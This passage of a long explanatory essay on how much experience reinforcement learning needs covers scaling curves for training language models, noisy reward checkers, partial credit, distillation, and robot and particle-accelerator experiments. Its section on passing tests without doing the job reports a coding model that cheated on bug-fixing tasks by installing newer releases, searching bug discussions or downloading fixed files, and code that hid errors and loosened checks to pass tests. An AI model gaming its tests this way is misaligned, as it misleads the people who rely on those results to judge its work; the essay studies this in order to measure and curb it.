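| *FlashNext-RL* | About 1,024 | Median 29,000 | Figures cover steps 5 to 15 |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, Pro | About 25,000 | Average 110,000 to 150,000 | $2.6 million |

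During training, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. The smaller Flash model's score rose from 48.7% to 65.7%, at a cost of $0.9 million.

By late 2026, models trained partly in this way had helped to settle famous open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that this result also had a machine-checked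 proof.

These results depended on more than reinforcement learning. The models also rely on pretraining and on long computation at the time of use, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, that OpenAI's earlier models o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, so that 18 months of gains came from later training. If so, those gains are good evidence for the value of that training, though it includes more than reinforcement learning.

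Controlled comparisons show more clearly what the training changes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with about 1.6 million attempts. They then classified the strategies it used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. For one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a faster binary search.

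A strategy missing from 16 samples might still appear in the next thousand, so its absence doesn't show that the trained model invented it. Cheng and colleagues also gave models up to 1,024 tries per problem. With that many tries, the untrained model solved more problems than the trained one on most mathematics tests, although it solved fewer with a single try. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Most of the evidence fits the view that training makes models more reliable at methods they already had, while somewhat expanding what they can solve where success had been rare.

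### What ten times more training buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with the computation $C$ used for reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out mathematics problems:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For the team's final recipe, $B$ was about 2, which means a run has made 20% of its possible gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times. The next doubling adds about four points.

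A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

Most design choices changed how fast a run approached its ceiling, and only a few moved the ceiling itself. In an early version of the recipe, for example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Small batches and short token limits gave better results at low compute budgets but worse results at higher ones, so a researcher who looks only at the latest score from a small pilot run can pick the wrong method.

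Model size also made a large difference. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Scout uses more computation per token, so if its attempts were about as long as the smaller model's, it needed fewer than a sixth as many. This saving should matter more where attempts are expensive, although someone must first pay to pretrain the larger model.

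The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the ceiling may not apply to problems from other sources. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves and found that how reliable the curves were depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. They also trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

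*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) gives a much less favourable estimate. It compares two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots scores against the computation used for training, and the other against the computation used to answer each question. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computation.

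A later chart for o3 fits this rule, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o3, which had about ten times as much training as o1, matched o1's scores with roughly a third as many tokens.

Ord argues that companies could afford such poor returns only because they started by spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If its cost grows from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, the total rises by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point by July 2025, based on its launch chart for Grok 4. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before cheap scaling ended.

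Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that answering computation is often the better choice for tasks that a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI had removed the absolute numbers from the charts, the slopes are based on a few points, and methods have probably improved since. It cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best recipe gained more than twice as much as ordinary GRPO for each increase in computation.

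If the pass rate can range from 0 to 100%, Ord's slope corresponds to a $B$ of about 0.3, far below the value of about 2 for Khatri's recipe. Much of this gap probably arises because the curves measure different things. Khatri and colleagues tested problems similar to the training set, left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours and measured progress towards a ceiling of about 61%, while OpenAI's charts show results on a separate competition. Neither slope can safely be applied to a new domain.

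Epoch AI also argues that the cost of long answers is temporary, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. After accounting for the higher price per token, the cost fell by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of that decline may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in general use.

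Both sides may be right, because falling prices don't make the training curve steeper. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that progress continued past the point where Ord expected cheap scaling to end, but they don't show how much of it came from more training. Falling chip prices also help only when the learner's attempts run on chips. If a treatment policy improved along Ord's curve, raising its success rate from 33% to 66% would take a hundred times as many patients, whatever the price of computing.

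### Longer tasks and the cost of building them

A math competition problem yields a reward after perhaps 12,000 tokens. The average attempt in *MiMo-V2.6* is about ten times as long, and the tests still return only a pass or a fail. That paper's timeline covers 30 updates, or about 750,000 attempts, so the Pro model's attempts cost at most about $3.50 each. That could be nearly a hundred times the four cents per attempt for R1-Zero, though still far less than an hour of human work would cost.

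The run in *FlashNext-RL* had to collect an average of 1,393 attempts per update to get about 1,024 useful ones, because groups of attempts that all pass or all fail give no gradient. Attempts longer than 64,000 tokens made up 7.7% of all attempts but used 19% of the tokens.

People also have to build the tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, a working copy of a commercial website to train models on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. More than 35 companies sell such environments. Doctors, lawyers and accountants write tasks for their own fields and specify how to grade them. A developer pays these costs only once, because it can reuse an environment for later models and run as many copies as the hardware allows.

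Material for programming tasks is free, but most of it is unusable. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and keeps only those that fix a described problem, come with tests and can run in a container. At least one test has to fail before the fix, and all the relevant tests have to pass afterwards. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes.

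Language models now do much of the work of building environments and tasks. One method has a model insert bugs into working programs and keeps the bugs that break an existing test. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generating environments and tasks took about 3,500 GPU-hours and $2,800 in fees, while the experiments took 61,000 GPU-hours. Building tasks that can be simulated may therefore come to take as little computing and money as attempting them. A model can write a plausible copy of an office application because people designed the original to follow rules, but simulating a patient would require biology that nobody has worked out.

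### Passing the tests without doing the job

Xiaomi's engineers found that their model sometimes solved bug-fixing tasks by looking up the answer. When asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. In other cases it searched the discussion of the original bug or downloaded the fixed file.

The engineers cut off network access and deleted all later versions from each repository's history. They then had a second AI agent look for remaining shortcuts, fixed those it found, and repeated the process until it found none. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts during the final run. With 25,000 attempts per update, that could still mean nearly 500 cases of cheating in each update.

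Honest solutions can also be poor. When Xiaomi trained a model on test results alone, audits from a maintainer's point of view found that its code increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and added branches for situations that might never arise. These practices raise the chance of passing an unknown test but make the program harder to maintain. The tests could not penalise them, though a human maintainer could reasonably reject the code.

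Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error in a checker the training can tolerate. Let TPR be the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Their difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability $p$ of producing a wrong solution changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

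where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. A checker that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6, and the model still learns, only more slowly. If the checker accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones, training makes the model worse.

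Rad and colleagues confirmed the switch by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

The result is reassuring about random errors, but Xiaomi's shortcuts are systematic. A model that has learned to copy the answer passes every time it does so. The checker's error rate on these wrong solutions is therefore close to 100%, and training will reinforce the copying. The average $J$ over all wrong solutions may look acceptable at the start of training and fall as the model produces more of the ones that pass.

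Learned reward models have the same weakness. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek used one trained on DeepSeek-V3's comparisons of pairs of answers, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* shows why, with an example in which the preference reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

### Choosing tasks and giving partial credit

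The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same mark, so the simplest way to make training more efficient is to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts, which sped up learning and raised the level of performance it could eventually reach. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) steers training towards the pass rates at which a mark is most informative. For an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, the method used 19% fewer GPU-hours than the baseline by one measure and 29% fewer by another.

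A robotics team could also choose tasks of medium difficulty, but a hospital can't turn away patients whose outcomes are easy to predict. Finding out which cases are informative itself takes attempts.

Partial credit lets a learner get more from the same attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer. Another measured word overlap, so "President Barack Obama" would earn 0.8 if the reference was "Barack Obama". A third also gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format.

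The exact-match reward did worst for all three random seeds, even when the researchers scored the models by exact match. The model made only five attempts per question, so an all-or-nothing reward often gave every attempt the same score. The best run, which used partial credit, raised the average exact-match score from 9.2% to 35.2%. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment with larger models in which partial credit did worse than exact match, because the model learned to exploit it by giving no answers at all.

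*MiMo-V2.6* describes two ways Xiaomi rewarded quality as well as correctness. For easy programming tasks, an AI grader scored each solution and the way the model had worked, and Xiaomi multiplied the test result by both scores. A passing solution with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earned 0.4, while a failing one earned nothing. Sixteen passing attempts could then receive sixteen different rewards, so the model could still learn from the group.

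For harder tasks, the grader compared all 16 attempts and moved credit from the worse passing solutions to the better ones. For example, if four attempts pass, each starts with an advantage of 0.75, for a total of 3. If the grader halves the weight of the worse two, rescaling to keep the total at 3 gives them an advantage of 0.5 each and the better two 1.0 each. In a trial with the Flash model, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 with this grading. Without it, attempts grew so long that many reached the token limit, and progress was hard to sustain. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the Pro model's training cost.

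Graded outcomes would also work well for real attempts. A surgeon can record blood loss and recovery time as well as survival, and a robot can measure how far it moved a cup. However, comparing 16 attempts from the same start would not work with patients.

Scoring individual steps is harder even in software. For reasoning, DeepSeek rejected neural reward models, including those trained to judge each step. Xiaomi used a narrower method that checks only for definite mistakes, such as a badly formed command. The faulty passage gets no reinforcement if the attempt succeeds, and a larger penalty than the rest if it fails. Rules like these need no extra attempts, so they would suit a laboratory where logs record whether a technician or a robot skipped a step, though they can't be used to judge whether a well-executed step was a good idea.

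### Using an attempt more than once

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep the attempts from several recent rounds and train a small network to choose which ones to reuse. The network's input is ten facts about each attempt, including its reward, length, age and number of earlier uses in training. After an update, the system trains the small network on whether the average reward rose in the next batch. The method improved accuracy and training efficiency on six mathematics tests with three policy-gradient algorithms.

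Reusing old attempts is optional when new ones cost four cents each, but would be essential if they cost thousands of dollars. The version that Lu and colleagues tested still needs a steady supply of new attempts, because it uses the next batch to judge its choices. With a few hundred real episodes a year, those judgments would be based on a very noisy signal.

### Learning from a teacher

In *distillation*, a smaller model learns from text that a stronger one has written. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them chains of reasoning in which a version of R1 had reached the right answer. It also trained a separate version of one of these models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, by reinforcement learning without distillation. That training ran for more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, or more than five million attempts in total. *DeepSeek-R1*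 reports that the distilled version solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's own output, by giving the probability it would have assigned to each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Learning from the teacher's probabilities reached 74.4% on AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

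Distillation transfers a teacher's abilities to other systems without repeating the attempts needed to train the teacher. It would work just as well for a robot or a medical system, provided that a competent teacher exists, but there is none for a disease that nobody can yet treat.

### Learning from written feedback

A failed program usually prints an error message and shows the line where it stopped, but ordinary policy-gradient training reduces this information to one number.

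*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. The system tries a few tasks, then a language model reads the record of what happened, including any error messages, and rewrites the instructions. GEPA keeps several versions that are each best at some tasks and develops them further. It did better than GRPO on average across the paper's tests and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. Better instructions can only draw on abilities the model already has, so this is another case where a few bits of information have a large effect.

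In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use written feedback to update a model's weights. The model makes an attempt, then recomputes the probability of every token in that attempt with the feedback in its context. Training moves the probabilities it gives without the feedback towards these revised ones, so the model acts as its own teacher. On hard problems with a pass-or-fail reward, the method needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

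Of these ways to reduce the experience needed, this one is probably the most useful outside software. An engineer's account of why a part broke, or a doctor's notes on a treatment that failed, may contain far more information than the final outcome. But a doctor's explanation may be wrong, whereas an error message comes from the program that failed and is usually accurate. A learner that relies on the doctor's explanation will need data from more patients to find out whether it is right.

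### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen mathematics model on one problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the score from training on about 1,200 problems. Most of the gain came from learning the expected answer format, but 8.6 percentage points remained after the researchers accounted for this.

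The model still made hundreds of new attempts at the problem for every update. The method reduces the number of questions with known answers that someone has to write and check. Hospitals wouldn't benefit from training on a single case, because they have plenty of cases and can't repeat any of them.

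## Experiments on robots and other physical machines

A robot arm that takes ten seconds to plug in a cable needs ten seconds for every practice attempt, however fast its computer is. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of limit slows training in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They trained the same algorithm, DQN, on the Atari game Breakout in three set-ups. In the first, DQN played an ordinary simulated copy. In the second, it saw the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, but the game still waited for each move. In the third, the game ran on a separate computer without waiting, and DQN pressed keys through a device that imitates a keyboard and holds each key for 116 milliseconds, as an average typist does.

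Ten million steps took 0.3 days in simulation, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days in the full physical set-up. That is 2.6 milliseconds per step in simulation and 165 milliseconds in the full physical set-up. Running a second copy to save time would need another camera, another keyboard device and two more computers.

The slower learners also learned less from the same number of steps. The simulated learner reached about 1,160% of the human score, compared with 65% for the camera learner and 49% for the fully physical one. Each set-up had one training run, so the gap between 65% and 49% could be due to chance, but the simulated learner's lead over both is too large for chance to explain.

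These figures include none of the wear, resets and supervision that robots add.

### Training in a simulator first

Physics simulators that run on graphics processors avoid these problems and can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. The sim-to-real gap appears when a policy relies on details that are true only in the simulator.

Zhou and colleagues took the policy that had scored 1,160% in simulation and tested it on the physical set-up, where it scored 2%, barely better than random play. It did no better when the game waited for each move and the camera images were the only difference from simulation, so the change in images was enough to make it fail. The camera images were only a little darker, blurrier and more distorted than the originals, and a person could have played from them without trouble.

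The standard remedy is *domain randomisation*, which gives each simulated copy slightly different physics or a slightly different appearance. A policy that works on all the copies is more likely to work on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) used this method for an arm that picks up a cube, varying the lighting, camera position, colours and brightness.

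The number of variations mattered a lot. As and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk with either 128 or 8,192 randomised copies. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained with 128 copies was less stable and earned much lower rewards. The policy trained with 8,192 copies walked well without any practice in the real world.

Walking on flat ground is a favourable case because simulators reproduce it fairly accurately. They are worse at modelling contact between objects and at producing realistic images. The simulation-trained arm found the real cube and approached it, but often failed to grasp and lift it. A remote-controlled race car overshot its parking spot because its simulator modelled skidding tyres poorly. Policies trained with PPO also performed worse on the real machines than in simulation, so the choice of algorithm did not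 cause the drop.

### Resets that only a simulator allows

A simulator can also place a robot in any state, so the backward method for opening the twenty-step lock can be used for physical tasks. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) applied it to 14 simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg in a hole and having a humanoid robot move a box. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

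The starting point begins near the end of a demonstration and moves back four steps whenever the policy succeeds reliably. The system then expands to other starting positions, giving priority to those from which the policy succeeds sometimes, but less than 75% of the time.

With 1,024 copies running in parallel and one demonstration per task, the method reached a success rate of nearly 100% within an hour. None of the three comparison methods did. Choi and colleagues also removed the demonstrator's actions and kept only the demonstration's states, which made almost no difference, so the demonstration was useful mainly for providing states to start from.

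A real robot can't use this list in the same way. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that resets to arbitrary states are "typically only feasible in simulation". A technician can set up a few such states by hand, but not a thousand at once. Choi and colleagues also didn't test their policies on real robots, where the sim-to-real gap would still be a problem.

### Continuing on the real machine

If a policy trained in simulation almost works, it can go on learning on the real robot. In more than 100 such training runs on the arm, the four-legged robot and the race car, As and colleagues found that simply continuing the training can destroy what the policy has already learned.

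The problem starts with the critic, the network that predicts how well an action will turn out. It was trained in the simulator, and some of its predictions are too high for the real machine. The policy shifts towards the actions that the critic overrates. This takes the robot into states that the critic's training covered even less well, so the predictions get worse and skew the policy further.

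As and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the damage done by one policy update:

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \beta\, c\, q^{M}\, \|e\|$$

The left side is the distance between the actual policy update and the one an accurate critic would have produced. On the right, $e$ is the critic's error, $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate, and $c$ measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic. The critic is updated $M$ times for every policy update, and each critic update leaves at most a fraction $q$ of the error. If $q$ is 0.9, at most 90% of the error remains after one critic update and at most about 12% after 20.

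The team therefore updated the critic 20 times for every policy update and gave the policy a very low learning rate. When it updated both networks equally often and with the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved.

Data from previous trials on the same real robot also made later trials faster. The learner can begin by drawing half of each training batch from earlier experience, then gradually reduce that share to zero. If no old data is available, the robot can run its unchanged policy for a few episodes before learning starts.

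With these precautions, the arm picked up the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets and sending data over the internet. The car parked faster and more accurately after 20 attempts. The result for the four-legged robot is less informative, because As and colleagues had deliberately made its task harder by training it in simulation at a third of the usual forward speed. A person reset the robots between episodes and monitored their safety.

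The ten minutes cover one successful run. The team used a hundred or so other runs to work out which settings to use, and someone with a new kind of robot might have to repeat that work.

### Demonstrations, corrections and a pretrained model

Some teams skip the simulator and reduce the need for practice in other ways. SERL and its extension HIL-SERL train a small policy and critic directly on the robot. In HIL-SERL, an operator records some demonstrations, watches the robot practise, and takes over when it is about to go wrong. The demonstrations, corrections and robot's attempts go into a replay buffer for off-policy learning. According to *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), systems of this kind have learned tasks that involve delicate contact within hours of robot time.

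These small policies start with little knowledge of how robots move. Xu's team, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, instead started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models can attempt many tasks but are often slow and clumsy in the last millimetre of a movement. Retraining the whole network on a few hundred attempts would be inefficient, so the team kept it unchanged during practice and trained a small policy to adjust the movements it produced.

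The method first needs one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task, recorded by people steering the robot remotely. The team uses them to adapt the large model and to train an add-on that compresses the model's view of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". The add-on learns what to keep because a second network has to reconstruct the original from the compressed version. During practice, the small policy receives the token, the robot's own position and the movement $\tilde{a}$ that the large model proposes. It learns to choose a movement $a$ that maximises

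$$Q(x, a) - \beta\,\|a - \tilde{a}\|^2$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the critic's prediction for that movement in situation $x$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. The robot therefore practises small variations on a sensible movement. Removing the penalty did more damage than any other change the team tried.

Each choice covers ten motor commands, or a fifth of a second. The hard part of a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, so the policy makes 25 to 100 choices in an episode instead of 250 to 1,000. The learner finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, and having fewer choices makes it much easier to work out which ones led to success.

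Xu and colleagues tested four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. Each task took 400 to 1,000 practice episodes, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Those times exclude resets and other overhead, which can take up most of the time. On the Ethernet task, the first five minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect.

Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the easier charger and Ethernet tasks, where the large model already did well, the robot mainly gained speed, completing the hardest part about three times faster. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. It also learned to press on the connector and wiggle it until it slid in, a technique that none of the demonstrations contained.

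The team compared four other methods on the Ethernet task, giving each the same amount of data. Imitating the human corrections succeeded about as often as Xu's method but more slowly, and so did a method that steers the large model indirectly. HIL-SERL and another method that chooses one motor command at a time failed to learn the task. The test was hard for HIL-SERL because it was designed for ten commands per second and a restricted range of movement, and here it had to issue 50 per second with no such restriction. The comparison supports grouping commands more than it counts against HIL-SERL, since Xu's own method also became unreliable when it chose one command at a time.

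In all four tasks, a person had to hand control to the small policy at the right moment during practice and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The robot drove 65% of its screws correctly, which is too unreliable for factory use.

### Ninety-six robots at once

A thousand robots would collect data a thousand times faster than one, if they could all learn from each other's attempts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this idea with up to 96 two-armed robots that shared one policy. In the longest of its five tasks, which took two to three minutes, a robot had to put a phone, case, charger, cable and manual in the right places in a box and close the lid.

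People first trained a starting policy through demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The robots learned by imitating their successful attempts. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more often on the actions taken in those moments. The method needs real attempts marked as successes or failures, as policy-gradient learning does, but it isn't a policy-gradient method because its update never makes a failed action less likely.

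Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, so a larger fleet produced more data. The researchers then ran 120 test attempts on two robots that had not taken part in training.

| Policy for packing the phone | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| After training with 16 robots | 86.7% |
| After training with 96 robots | 98.3% |

The improvement with 16 robots is nine more successes in 120 attempts, which could be chance. The improvement with 96 robots is far too large to be chance. With eight robots, training made the policy worse than it was at the start, both on this task and on assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough successes to cover the different ways of failing.

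Even with 16 robots, the success rate fell to 64.2%, well below that of the starting policy, when the system imitated all successes equally instead of searching for relevant ones. Adding robots therefore helps little without a good way to use the data they collect.

Average success across the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3% with the largest fleet used for each task. This was 12.3 points higher than the RL Token method, but that method ran on a single robot, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the learning method and how much from the amount of data. The policies also outperformed people steering the same robots remotely by an average of 16.7 points, though a person packing the box by hand would be much harder to beat.

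The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with a lunch break, and produced 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. A single robot working eight hours a day would have needed about 82 days. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, at seven attempts per second, produced the same number of attempts about every 22 minutes.

Only 65 of the fleet's robots were working at a typical moment, while the rest were waiting for a reset or a repair. Thirty faults affected 22 of the robots but took up only 1.3% of the total robot time, because the others kept working. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have collected a third as many attempts if every update had waited for all the robots to finish an attempt. The operators had to mark and reset about 24 attempts a minute. Adding robots reduces the number of days an experiment takes but doesn't reduce this work.

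*Learning while Deploying* (2026) used a smaller fleet of 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that take three to five minutes. It trained a critic on the fleet's attempts and used the critic to improve the policy, which is closer to standard reinforcement learning. A single policy averaged 95% success across the tasks, with the largest gains on the longest ones. People also corrected the robots during practice, so trial and error accounts for only part of the improvement.

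For tasks that last a few minutes, a large fleet can make up for slow robots if the starting policy is fairly good. But 96 robots are far fewer than the copies a simulator can run, and each physical robot needs floor space, maintenance and someone to tidy its table.

### Tuning particle accelerators

Most particle accelerators are one of a kind, so researchers can't build a fleet of them. Scientists share limited beam time, and a badly steered beam can damage the machine. Operators have to adjust many magnets together to keep the beam on course. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) reviews attempts to automate this work.

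At AWAKE, an experiment at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, researchers trained a policy from scratch on the real machine to steer an electron beam with eleven controls. Its reward at each step was

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the measured position of the beam at monitor $i$, $x_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the desired position and $N$ is the number of monitors. Training took about 350 adjustments, or half an hour of beam time. No pretrained model was involved, but the reward gave the learner a graded score after every adjustment instead of a single pass or fail at the end.

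Training a second policy entirely in simulation removed the need for even that half-hour on the machine. This policy brought the real beam to within 2 millimetres of its path in one or two adjustments, performing as well as the policy trained on the machine. The physics of steering a beam is much better understood than the physics of a gripper touching a cube.

Researchers at the German laboratory DESY trained a policy to focus and position the beam of the ARES accelerator. The training took millions of steps in simulation, with randomly misaligned magnets and different incoming beams. The researchers compared the policy with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no training and chooses each new setting using a statistical model fitted to those tried so far. In 300 simulated trials, the policy's typical final error was about a tenth of that of Bayesian optimisation. In 22 trials on the real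 accelerator, the policy still did better in most, but its advantage was smaller. Two experienced operators got slightly closer to the target than the policy but took about ten times as long.

Anzalone reports that Bayesian optimisation is still the better choice when no fast simulator exists or when engineers often rearrange the machine. Building the simulator and designing the reward take a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if operators use the policy many times.

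A trained policy can also go out of date. In another AWAKE study, policies set up the beam in a handful of steps, while ordinary optimisers needed up to a few hundred. Weeks or months later, the same policies needed more steps or failed, because the machine had drifted and the same settings no longer produced the same beam. A policy for a machine that drifts may therefore need new experience, unlike a policy for chess, where the rules stay the same.

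Some physical machines, however, supply experience quickly. At KARA, a ring-shaped accelerator in Karlsruhe, the beam goes round about 2.7 million times a second. A small policy on a special chip damps unwanted oscillations, making each decision in 2.8 microseconds. Researchers trained it from scratch on the real ring with PPO, which usually needs too much data for real robots, but a second of beam time can supply hundreds of thousands of decisions. The policy performed about as well overall as the ring's existing commercial controller and damped the oscillations faster.

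### What came before the practice

The shortest training times in these experiments leave out a great deal of preparation.

| Experiment | Preparation | Practice on the real machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm lifting a cube, As and colleagues | Training in 512 parallel simulations | About 10 minutes, with resets | Almost always succeeds |
| Driving a screw, Xu and colleagues | A pretrained model and 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations | About 5 hours, without resets | 20% to 65% |
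| Packing a phone, *Learning from Fleet Experience* | A pretrained model, demonstrations and corrections | 660 robot-hours | 79.2% to 98.3% |
| Steering the AWAKE beam, Anzalone | None for the policy trained on the machine | About half an hour | Keeps the beam on its path |

The pretrained models account for most of it. According to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0, the model used in the 96-robot study, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, equal to five years of full-time work for one person steering a robot. A later model from the same family as the one Xu's team used was trained on "tens of thousands of hours". Before such models existed, robots needed more practice. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier project by Google and UC Berkeley in which seven robots made 580,000 real grasps to reach a success rate of 96%. The drop from 580,000 attempts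 to 1,000 overstates the progress, because picking up many different objects is a broader task than driving one kind of screw.

Developers collect the 10,000 hours of data once and can reuse the model for any number of tasks, just as they can reuse a pretrained language model for every later training run. For someone who already has the model, a new skill takes only a few more hours of practice, so the full 10,000 hours should not be counted against each one.

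The total practice time depends on how often those hours have to be repeated. Each policy in Xu's experiments learned one task, and the fleet's test robots were the same model as the ones that had practised. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. If a warehouse handled 1,000 products and each needed five hours of practice, the robots would need 5,000 hours in total, which is about seven months of non-stop work for one robot or a little over two days for 96. Skills that carry over from one product to the next would reduce the total, but these experiments tested few changes from one product to another.

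The robots were also partly competent before practice began. The arm could already find the cube, the screwdriving robot succeeded one time in five, and the phone-packing policy succeeded about four times in five. Practice then made these policies faster and more reliable, but practice alone would do little for a robot that never succeeds.

Confirming that a policy is reliable also takes a lot of experience. The phone-packing policy failed twice in its 120 tests, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%. A fleet can narrow that range quickly because each test takes about three minutes, but it can't shorten the test itself. If the task were to glue a joint that has to last a year, 96 robots could glue thousands of joints in a day, but their operators would still wait a year to find out which ones held.

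## Experiments with learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, lets a policy get more practice from a limited number of real attempts. The model trains on recordings of those attempts, and the policy then practises on the model's predictions, with many copies running at once. Researchers call this *model-based* reinforcement learning, and EfficientZero used a form of it on Atari games.

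### Learning to walk in an hour

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, tried this on four robots, without a hand-built simulator or demonstrations. Their method is a loop:

- The robot acts with its current policy and stores what its sensors record.
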